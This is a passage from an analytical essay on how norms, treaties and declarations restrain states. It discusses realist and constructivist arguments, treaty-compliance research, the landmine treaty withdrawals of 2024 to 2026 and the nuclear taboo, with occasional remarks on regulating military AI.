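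Focal points also help states agree on when to punish. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the written rules on chemical and biological weapons enabled states to coordinate near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Without a shared definition of a breach, each government would have had to judge for itself whether Iraq's actions called for a response.

States may still disagree about where to draw the line. Fearon argues that nearly all international cooperation begins with bargaining over which agreement to adopt. If two agreements are worth *x* and *y* per unit of time to a state, and it discounts the future at rate *r*, getting the better one is worth an extra (*x* − *y*)/*r*. A more patient state has a lower *r*, so it has more to gain by holding out for its preferred terms. Patience can therefore delay an agreement, even though it also makes the agreement enforceable.

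### Publics and courts at home

People can use an international norm to put pressure on their own government. Finnemore and Sikkink describe advocates of minority positions who cite international norms to strengthen their case in domestic debates. A 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva explains when, according to research on international institutions, such pressure should work. Joining an institution should change a state's behaviour most if the groups that favour compliance were poorly organised beforehand and their opponents were already organised. In trade, for example, firms that compete with imports may already be lobbying while exporters are not, and membership gives the exporters a reason to start. If both sides were already organised, joining should make little difference.

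Domestic courts can enforce an international rule if domestic law incorporates it. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the military commissions President Bush had created to try detainees at Guantánamo Bay violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. No foreign government had to threaten the United States to get this result. But Congress authorised a revised system of commissions within months, which shows how much such enforcement depends on the legislature.

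If domestic pressure makes states comply with norms, states with independent courts, a free press and competitive elections should comply better, and a country's behaviour should change when its domestic politics do. Domestic pressure should have little effect on secret programmes unless somebody leaks them. It can also weaken a norm, since voters who feel threatened may demand the weapon that the norm forbids.

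### Persuasion and acculturation

Persuasion changes a government's mind about what is right or what serves its interests. Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, contrasts it with social influence, in which a state conforms for status or approval. He says that scholars who see institutions as contracts have neglected both processes, partly because changes in what a state wants are hard to observe. He also questions the usual advice that small groups cooperate best. His doubt makes sense for social influence, since praise from a hundred governments probably counts for more than praise from five.

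In *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) define **acculturation** as the process by which states adopt the behaviour of those around them without being bribed, threatened or convinced. Their later book, *Socializing States*, includes mimicry, status-seeking and identification with a group in this process. They criticise lawyers for designing treaties as if states responded only to coercion or persuasion. Finnemore and Sikkink report experiments in which individuals made objectively false statements rather than contradict their group, though such findings are hard to extend to states.

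A persuaded government can be expected to comply in private as well as in public, and to continue after any reward has ended, though a new government that does not share its convictions may stop. An acculturated government can be expected to copy what similar countries do, even when this does not suit its own circumstances, and to care more about the visible parts of a rule than about the rest. It might set up a review board for new weapons but give the board no staff. Goodman and Jinks call this gap between commitment and practice "decoupling". In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008), they accept that decoupling is an important objection to relying on acculturation, because acculturation might make non-compliance permanent. An empty commitment can still give domestic critics something to cite, but only where critics are free to speak.

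Acculturation can spread weapons as well as restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument by Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman that developing states may buy high-tech arms because modern states are supposed to have them, rather than because they expect to need them in war. If governments come to see military AI as a mark of a modern army, the desire for status that leads them to sign declarations could also lead them to acquire it.

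### Military training and procedure

Armed forces turn general rules into manuals, drills and approval procedures. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, so that officers consider the law while they are still planning an attack. Soldiers under pressure tend to do what they have practised. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, they ask "What am I supposed to do now?" rather than how to get what they want.

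If training sustains a norm, compliance should outlast the political reasons for it. A leader who wants to use a forbidden weapon may find that no unit has trained with it, no plan includes it and several officers would have to sign unfamiliar orders. But a determined government can rewrite its procedures, so training delays a breach more than it prevents one. Breaches should be common in situations the manuals do not cover, which is a particular problem with new technology. Training can also work against restraint. Armies teach soldiers to risk their lives for strategic goals, and they can teach crews to trust a machine's recommendation as thoroughly as to question it.

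### The realist objection

Mearsheimer would regard most of these mechanisms as minor. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that all states have some capacity to attack, that none can be certain of the others' intentions, that each wants above all to survive, and that each thinks strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as they can get. In his view, institutions, which he defines as negotiated rules for how states should cooperate and compete, reflect the distribution of power and have "no independent effect on state behavior". He is writing about whether institutions cause peace, but the argument applies equally to norms of restraint.

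He accepts that states cooperate, and cites the Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and eased both sides' fears of cheating. But he thinks that concern about relative gains limits cooperation, because a state will reject a deal that benefits it if its rival gains more. In the repeated game with *S* = 0, if each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the *d* needed at *k* = 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, no *d* below 1 is enough, because mutual restraint is then worth no more than mutual cheating. Few governments are likely to weigh a rival's gains this heavily, though some may come close in a contest over a technology they consider decisive.

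Fearon's work gives the realists another argument, although he does not draw their conclusion. States have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect nobody could enforce, so most existing agreements will be ones that were fairly easy to keep. A high rate of compliance would then be weak evidence that norms can restrain a state that badly wants to break one.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that governments would hardly put so much effort into institutions that had no effect. Mearsheimer attributes this effort to an American ideology hostile to realism, but Keohane and Martin find that hard to reconcile with the influence of realist ideas on policy. Their point about effort is sound, but an institution can be useful to powerful states without restraining them. Ruggie (1995) notes that after the Second World War, American policymakers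 had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, which realists consistently opposed. This suggests that power alone did not determine what the strongest state wanted.

Constructivists make the more fundamental reply that norms help to determine what counts as an interest or a loss. A state that uses a weapon in violation of a norm can lose the support of its allies. Realists can accept much of this and answer that the loss is only as great as the power of the states imposing it. The claim about interests is harder for them to accept. If a norm has changed what a government wants, the government may not regard the forbidden act as a gain. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the question of whether states follow norms or interests, since following a norm can itself be in a state's interest.

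Constructivists are right about the wording of the question, but their answer makes the theory harder to test. A constructivist can attribute any interest to a norm, and a realist can find some material interest behind almost any act of restraint. The dispute can be tested against evidence only if researchers establish what a state stood to gain before they look at what it did.

### Evidence that would separate norms from interests

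The mechanisms give different answers in two revealing situations.

| Reason for complying | If a breach would stay secret | If other states begin to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Cheats | Cheats in return |
| Reputation | Cheats | Cheats more readily, as breaches attract less notice |
| Focal point | Complies if it gains nothing by departing alone | Looks for a new line, or abandons restraint |
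| Domestic pressure | Cheats unless it fears a leak | Depends on voters and judges |
| Persuasion | Complies | Complies for as long as the conviction lasts |
| Acculturation | Keeps up appearances | Follows the states it identifies with |
| Training and procedure | Complies until someone changes the orders | Complies until someone changes the orders |

The strongest evidence against realism would be a case in which a state gave up a real advantage although nobody could have punished it. The state's military planners would have to have judged the forbidden weapon useful, and its leaders could not have feared retaliation or exposure. Internal records would also need to show that the leaders refused to use the weapon because they thought doing so was wrong, or that nobody proposed using it although it was ready. Private records matter most because leaders have a strong incentive to give moral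 explanations in public. A few clear cases would refute the claim that norms have no independent effect, but they would not show that such restraint is common.

Realism would gain support if states changed their conduct as military circumstances changed, while the norm stayed the same. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty seem to fit this pattern, since they came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines seem more useful to nearby states. Realism alone does not easily explain why Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to remain, although Norway's military need may have been smaller because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north.

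Cases that clearly show a norm restraining a state are rare, partly because secret breaches go unrecorded, which makes compliance look better than it was. Archives may also take decades to open. Wartime decisions about nuclear and chemical weapons come closest to a proper test, because the stakes were high and historians can now read much of what officials said to one another in private.

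## Do binding treaties restrain states better than norms do?

States usually keep the treaties they join, but this does not by itself show that making a standard binding works, because governments choose which treaties to write and join, and may promise only what they were going to do anyway. Researchers who have tried to separate the effect of law from that choice disagree about how large the effect is. They find an effect most often in trade and finance, where the other side can retaliate, or where a treaty provides for penalties.

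### What each form offers

The usual case for treaties is that they make promises more credible, as Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). A precise text leaves a government fewer excuses for breaking its promise. Ratification requires the government to show that it has support at home. An American president, for example, needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A treaty can also give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter military sites. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to eighteen on-site inspections a year.

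Breaking a treaty may also damage a state's reputation more than dropping a policy does. Abbott and Snidal see some evidence of this in the nineteenth-century United States, which often broke its treaties with Native American nations and was careful to distinguish them from its treaties with European states. They infer that the damage to its reputation would otherwise have spread.

The same features make treaties slow to negotiate and hard to change. Abbott and Snidal argue that states prefer softer forms when they want to protect their sovereignty or cannot foresee what a rule will cost them. This uncertainty is a serious problem with AI. A treaty could ban training a model with more than a set amount of computation, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less, so the limit would need frequent revision. A vaguer rule would last longer, but somebody would have to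 interpret it. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, leaves precision out of his main criteria because how much a precise rule helps depends on whether some institution can later fill in the details of a looser one.

Raustiala distinguishes an agreement's legal status from its substance (how much it requires states to change) and its structure (its arrangements for monitoring and for handling breaches). Abbott, Keohane and colleagues treated legal obligation as a matter of degree, but Raustiala treats a text as either binding or not, with only substance and structure varying by degree. Making an agreement binding can weaken its substance, because a government that fears being legally held to it may insist on less demanding terms.

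Two arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow suggest that binding treaties do not always restrain states more than informal pledges do. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. Neither side signed anything, but together they withdrew thousands of warheads. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was legally binding, but the White House, in a fact sheet that Raustiala quotes, described it as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced. It had no verification measures of its own, and either party could leave on three months' notice. Its ceiling on warheads was to apply only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, but New START replaced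 the treaty in February 2011.

The 1991 pledges also had a weakness, because they did not provide for inspections. The American government could not confirm how many warheads Russia had destroyed, and it later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. The comparison shows only that an agreement's legal status does not reliably indicate how much it demands.

Non-binding texts also tend to attract more states. Raustiala observes that the states for which an agreement is most demanding are the least likely to join it, and that powerful states can usually shape the terms to suit themselves. A declaration is easier to join, but this is just as true for governments that intend to change nothing. Sweijs and Romansky warn that some states stretch a norm's wording to cover questionable conduct, and they think this can continue after the norm becomes law.

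### States join treaties they already mean to keep

In the 1990s the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states keep most treaties without being threatened, and that breaches come mainly from unclear texts or from states lacking the means to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that the record may be good because the treaties are undemanding. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs harsher penalties.

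A small model shows why high compliance cannot settle the matter. Suppose two states agree that each will cut its weapons by an amount *x*. The cut costs the state that makes it *x*²/2 and is worth *x* to the other, so each gains *x* − *x*²/2 a round, which is largest at *x* = 1. A state that cheats saves *x*²/2 once, and from the next round on it loses a share *s* of its gains from the agreement. If each state values a payoff in the next round at 0.8 of the same payoff now, those later losses are worth four times one round's loss. Complying is then at least as good as cheating if

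*x*²/2 ≤ 4*s*(*x* − *x*²/2), which gives *x* ≤ 8*s*/(1 + 4*s*).

| Share of its gains a cheater loses (*s*) | Largest cut both states will keep (*x*) | Gain, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 82% |
| 5% | 0.33 | 56% |
| 2% | 0.15 | 27% |

States that understand this will agree only to a cut that they expect both to keep. Compliance would therefore be perfect in every row, even though the states in the last row miss nearly three-quarters of what they could have gained. Perfect compliance with a treaty or a declaration is thus weak evidence that it achieved much. A treaty that requires little at first may still be useful, because a promise that is easy to keep when it is signed can become demanding when circumstances change.

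The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a legal commitment concerns international payments. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which forbids them to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Members that have not accepted it may keep their old restrictions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted the article were less likely to restrict payments, even after she controlled for economic conditions.

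Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these states might differ from the others in ways no dataset records, such as a government's determination to keep its economy open. The Fund also encouraged members to accept the commitment only when they were ready to comply. When von Stein modelled states' decision to join and their later conduct together, she found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own, and concluded that the treaty "screens" states more than it constrains them.

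Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. They also thought von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared members that had accepted the article with similar members that had not, they still found an effect. However, they could match states only on measured characteristics, which was the problem von Stein had raised. The size of the effect remains in doubt, but Simmons and Hopkins are right that screening and constraint are compatible. Screening is useful in itself because it helps other governments identify which states are serious. It works only if joining is burdensome enough to deter states that are not serious, and most declarations impose too little burden to do that.

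### The laws of war

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) covers interstate wars from the start of the twentieth century to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow rated each side's conduct towards each opponent on a four-level scale from full compliance to none, with separate ratings for subjects such as gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those protecting civilians. This is probably partly because an army uses gas only on orders from senior commanders, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian. If the pattern carried over to AI, states would comply better with a rule on systems that only a high command can release than with a rule on how junior operators treat a machine's recommendations.

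How well a state complied depended heavily on its enemy's conduct. The two sides' behaviour was more closely linked when both had ratified the relevant treaty, so joint ratification seems to strengthen reciprocity. But a state that matches its enemy's restraint may also match its violations. Ratification was associated with better conduct among democracies, but there was no clear difference among other governments.

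Two enemies may behave alike because they are fighting the same desperate war, not because each is responding to the other. States also choose which laws of war to ratify, so von Stein's objection applies here too. *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, examined interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states bound by treaties protecting civilians deliberately killed fewer of them. This result conflicts less with Morrow's than it seems to, because Morrow also found the law weakest on the treatment of civilians.

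### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled quantitative research on treaties of all kinds. They screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security), the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction.

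The study also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency requirements and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence, was associated with greater effectiveness. Global Strategy Lab, the institute that ran the study, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples in its summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions, perhaps because a country that loses market access can close its own market in return.

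The result on transparency seems to conflict with the logic of reciprocity, which depends on early detection. But many treaties rely for transparency on governments' reports about themselves, which reveal far less than an inspector can learn by counting missiles. Selection may also partly explain the result on enforcement. If states accept penalties mainly in treaties they are confident they will keep, adding penalties to a treaty they distrust could drive them away instead of improving their conduct.

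Treaties appear to have larger effects when they are evaluated early. In *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders), Hoffman writes that studies of the longer-term effects of ratification found much smaller effects, and that studies of entry into force found none. Poirier adds that earlier evaluations showed larger effects, as did treaties negotiated among very few countries. The researchers conclude that successful treaties work through socialisation and norms more than through law. If so, states might get much of the benefit from a non-binding declaration negotiated with the same attention. Alternatively, governments may have begun to change course before they negotiated, and the larger early effects may reflect a trend that the treaties did not cause.

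This evidence does not prove that non-binding norms do better, because Hoffman and colleagues estimated the effects of treaties without comparing them with those of declarations. The lack of a significant effect can also mean that the data were too poor to reveal one. Some of the harmful effects are doubtful too. Poirier notes that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour, but a country that joins may simply start counting working children more carefully. Global Strategy Lab concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, particularly for arms control, where each side can often enforce an agreement by threatening to rearm.

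### Leaving a treaty

A state can usually leave a treaty lawfully. Both the landmine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions require six months' notice with a full explanation of the reasons. No state gave notice that it was leaving either treaty until 2024, when Lithuania did so for the cluster munitions convention.

| State | Treaty | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
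| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania's government argued that Russia had never joined the cluster munitions treaty and was using the weapons in Ukraine, so Lithuania should not deny itself a useful means of defence. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland gave similar reasons for leaving the landmine treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed to be free to choose their weapons. They promised to keep observing humanitarian law, and Estonia said it had no plans to stockpile or use landmines. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave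 the landmine treaty too.

Other parties protested but did little more. More than forty countries expressed concern or regret at Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty. Norway regretted Finland's decision on mines and warned that weaker commitment in Europe would make it easier for others to use these weapons. The five states do not appear to have suffered any material penalty, and they kept their standing in NATO and the European Union. This was less pressure than a norm entrepreneur would have hoped for, since the theory of norm cascades relies heavily on pressure from similar states.

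Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that withdraws from the landmine treaty while at war remains bound by it until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Several parties objected that the treaty does not permit suspension. Their legal case was strong, but they could not make a country under invasion comply.

The treaty may still have restrained the states that left it more than a pledge would have. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining, so when it left it regained the right to have mines but not its old stockpile. The five governments also left openly, after parliamentary votes, rather than cheating in secret, and they left about three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States, which had only a pledge, changed its policy three times over roughly the same period. The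 Trump administration cancelled the 2014 landmine policy in January 2020, and the Biden administration restored most of it in June 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. None of these changes required a vote in Congress or six months' notice. The comparison is loose, since the United States was never willing to join the treaty, but it fits the view that treaties make a change of course slower and easier to see.

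Delay helps other states only if they can use the time. Six months may be enough to respond to a neighbour that has to start making mines again. It would help much less against a country that could begin training a forbidden AI model on computers it already owned.

### From declaration to treaty and back

Many treaties began as non-binding texts. Raustiala notes that the human rights conventions arguably build on the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. States did not adopt the two main covenants until 1966, eighteen years later. A crisis can speed up this process. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on telling other countries about nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a binding convention on the subject. They could move that fast partly because experts had already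 worked out much of the content.

A declaration can also have consequences without becoming a treaty. When the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, it valued the articles on European borders far more than those on human rights, and even American negotiators underestimated the text's effects. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups to hold their governments to the human rights articles. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these groups contributed to the end of communist rule.

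States also sometimes follow treaties they have not joined. In 1982 President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because he objected to its rules on deep seabed mining. In March 1983 he nevertheless announced that the United States would follow the convention's provisions on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation. Those provisions suited a country with a large navy, so the case provides little evidence about whether a treaty can make an outsider give up something it wants. It does show that a treaty's written rules can coordinate states that have not joined it.

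### Can a weak declaration block a stronger treaty?

Some advocates of treaties worry that a declaration will leave little demand for a treaty. Governments can claim to have dealt with the problem, the press loses interest, and diplomats who could have drafted binding rules spend years on follow-up meetings. A state that opposes a treaty may even sponsor a declaration for this purpose. Sweijs and Romansky report a related objection from writers on military AI, who fear that work on new norms diverts attention and resources from applying existing law. Global Strategy Lab raises a similar concern about treaties, warning that negotiating them may distract governments from more important initiatives.

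The non-binding statement on forests adopted at the 1992 Rio summit did not displace a treaty that states were otherwise about to conclude. Several developing countries had already refused to accept a binding convention, so negotiators salvaged what they could in a text whose official title begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles". No global forest convention has followed, and the statement may have made states more comfortable with later inaction.

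The history of landmines suggests the opposite. In 1996, states adopted modest binding rules, which could have served as an excuse to stop. Campaigners instead cited them as proof that the existing talks had failed, and a treaty banning the mines opened for signature nineteen months later.

The danger that a declaration will displace a binding treaty depends on whether such a treaty was within reach. If enough important states would accept binding rules, a declaration can give hesitant states a respectable reason to go no further, and advocates do better to hold out for a treaty. If those important states refuse to be bound at all, holding out will not produce a treaty, while a declaration at least gives critics a text to quote. Advocates seldom know which situation they are in, because governments that oppose a treaty have good reason to say they only want more time. A declaration that sets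 a date for reviewing whether binding rules are needed makes that excuse harder to repeat.

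## Did norms keep states from using nuclear and chemical weapons?

Norms probably helped keep states from using both weapons, though fear of retaliation explains much of their restraint. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use their stocks of poison gas. The best evidence for a norm is that the United States several times chose not to use these weapons against enemies that could not have retaliated in kind.

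### The case for a nuclear taboo

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a norm against the first use of nuclear weapons has developed since 1945, and that it is needed to fully explain why states have not used them since. She does not claim that the norm is the only cause or that it explains most of the restraint. She defines the taboo as the belief that using the weapons is forbidden, rather than the fact that states have not used them. In 1999 she thought the taboo was not yet "fully robust".

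Tannenwald compares four American decisions about using nuclear weapons, against Japan in 1945 and in the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. Mutual nuclear deterrence cannot explain the outcomes because it did not operate in any of these cases. If only material factors mattered, officials would have discussed targets, stockpiles, escalation and alternatives. If a norm mattered too, they would also have discussed the norm. They might have treated other people's disapproval as a drawback, which Tannenwald calls an instrumental effect, or they might have thought that using nuclear weapons was simply wrong.

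Tannenwald finds little sign of a norm against nuclear use in 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. Conventional bombing had already flattened large cities in Europe and Japan, and the few officials who had doubts about using the bomb had to justify holding it back. Tannenwald claims that the burden of proof later shifted to the people who wanted to use it.

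### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Only five years later, Truman faced possible defeat in Korea and did not use the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons: the stockpile was small and they wanted it for Europe, Korea offered few useful targets, and using the bomb without deciding the battle would make it less frightening to other enemies. Some officers disagreed about the targets. The head of the air force reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, but Truman refused to use one. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that world opinion would react very differently to atomic bombs, even if they achieved no more than conventional ones.

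After taking office in January 1953, Eisenhower wanted to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. He told the National Security Council that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. At the same meeting, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceded that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". These remarks are good evidence that the norm constrained them, because both men resented it and were speaking to their own advisers. But in May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo kept the United States from using the bomb casually and gained time. Nobody can know whether it would have held if the talks had failed.

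Vietnam is a harder test, since the United States lost. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later observed that small nuclear weapons could have hit ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He added that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, both said they had opposed nuclear use partly on moral grounds. People tend to remember their own motives favorably, so an account from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, may be better evidence. In 1965 he described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. They opposed one that would have had only conventional effects on the target because it still involved a nuclear explosion.

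Damage to the enemy cannot explain that reaction, but either moral conviction or Schelling's idea of a focal point can. Planners might have defended the limit of "no nuclear explosions" solely because they thought it was the only one both sides would recognise. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises later research for sorting all such reasoning into "rationalist" and "normative", and Cohen's planners could fit either category.

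Commanders in the field were less restrained. During the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland convened a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington soon closed it for fear of a leak. Cables that the New York Times reported in 2018 show that he had also begun a plan to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam before President Johnson stopped him.

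Nixon does not seem to have shared the taboo. In 1969 his staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have kept them secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. If so, the norm restrained him only because other people held it.

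By the 1991 Gulf War, senior American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 that the United States would not use them even in response to an Iraqi chemical attack, although his government let Iraq think it might. When the secretary of defense asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." Powell's memoirs say that he nevertheless ordered a study, which found that seriously damaging one Iraqi division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The coalition also had overwhelming conventional forces. The United States therefore gave up little by not using nuclear weapons, so the war is better evidence of how officials had come to think than of what the norm could prevent.

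Tannenwald also points out that the stigma on nuclear weapons drew scrutiny away from other kinds of destruction. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. Coalition attacks on Iraq's electricity and water systems killed vast numbers of civilians through disease and lack of food, water and medical care.

### Usefulness, precedent and tradition

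Deterrence explains why the superpowers did not attack each other after the late 1950s, but not why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands War or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. The best explanation other than norms is that nuclear weapons would not have helped much in those wars. American government science advisers, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, reached this conclusion about Vietnam in a secret 1967 report. They found that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage against dispersed forces in jungle, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons.

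Tannenwald replies that how useful nuclear weapons are depends partly on the norm. For example, American forces were unready for tactical nuclear war in 1950 partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for one. This is plausible, but it lets a defender of the taboo attribute almost any military objection partly to the taboo. In a later article, Tannenwald says rationalists could easily accept that a taboo exists, since a convention against using such destructive weapons is obviously sensible.

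T. V. Paul proposes a weaker norm in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), one that leaders follow mainly to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent. He prefers "tradition" to "taboo" because nuclear powers still plan for first use and openly reserve the right to it, which they would not do if they considered it unthinkable. His term fits Eisenhower and Nixon better, while Tannenwald's "taboo" fits McNamara and Rusk. The two accounts would differ most after a nuclear attack, because a tradition might end once someone had broken it, but people who thought the attack wrong would still think so.

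Russia's war in Ukraine has not settled whether norms prevent nuclear use. In the autumn of 2022 American officials feared that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon against Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Russia did not, but the United States had threatened catastrophic consequences, China and India had publicly signalled their opposition, and the military gain was doubtful. Any of these could have been enough to deter Russia, and the Russian records that might show its reasons are closed. That November the G20, which includes Russia, issued a leaders' declaration calling the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The wording is strong for a group with several nuclear powers among its members, but Russian officials went on making threats.

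### What Americans say they would do

Survey experiments test the taboo among ordinary people by giving different groups slightly different stories and comparing their answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told a national sample of Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both had the same chance of success, and just over half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by their military usefulness.

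In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) wanted a dilemma closer to the one Truman faced. In July 2015, they gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story in which Iran attacks a US warship and Congress declares war (Stanford News, 2017). Respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or end the war by striking an Iranian city. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports the results for strikes that would kill 100,000 people, and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports the result for two million deaths.

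| Strike offered | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Almost half |

The first two rows have the same number of deaths, so the difference between them measures aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. That difference is 11 percentage points, which shows some aversion but far from a taboo. Multiplying the deaths by twenty lowered support by less than 11 points. About 59% said they would approve if the president killed two million civilians in this way.

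The result depends on what respondents can choose. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated a key question from the Iran survey with variations. Most people who could answer in their own words rejected both of the original options in favour of negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets (University of Massachusetts Amherst, *New Research from UMass Amherst Political Scientist Shows Americans Would Oppose War Crimes*). More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents who had to think about law and ethics before answering were much less likely to support bombing the city.

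Carpenter and Montgomery show that many people dislike the dilemma, but not how they would choose if they had to. Sagan and Valentino had also tested a version with a diplomatic settlement that would leave Iran's supreme leader without political power. The Journalist's Resource reports that about as many respondents chose that settlement as the nuclear strike, so an alternative evidently does not always make the nuclear option unattractive. The studies suggest that the norm influences Americans when somebody reminds them of it or offers another way out, but influences them much less once they believe that American soldiers will otherwise die.

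*Atomic Aversion* may also make the public seem more calculating than it is. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) returned to the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults, recruited online in 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of expected American deaths, which ranged from 100 to 40,000 across versions of the scenario. But a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to none attracted more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. Support was also higher among people with punitive views on domestic questions such as the death penalty.

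Unlike a president, these respondents did not have to give an order, hear from generals and allies, or live with the consequences. Reid Pauly found in 2018 that the American officials and officers who played Cold War wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Surveys therefore cannot show that leaders lack a taboo. They do suggest that the American public might not stop a leader who wanted to break it, which weakens the part of Tannenwald's argument that rests on domestic opinion. Opinion abroad may restrain leaders more. Schwartz (2024) quotes an older assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while proportionately more people in Western Europe would doubt that it was just. This assessment was a prediction rather than a measurement, but Dulles and Nixon also acted on uncertain predictions of how the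 public would feel.

### Poison gas from the Hague to Hitler

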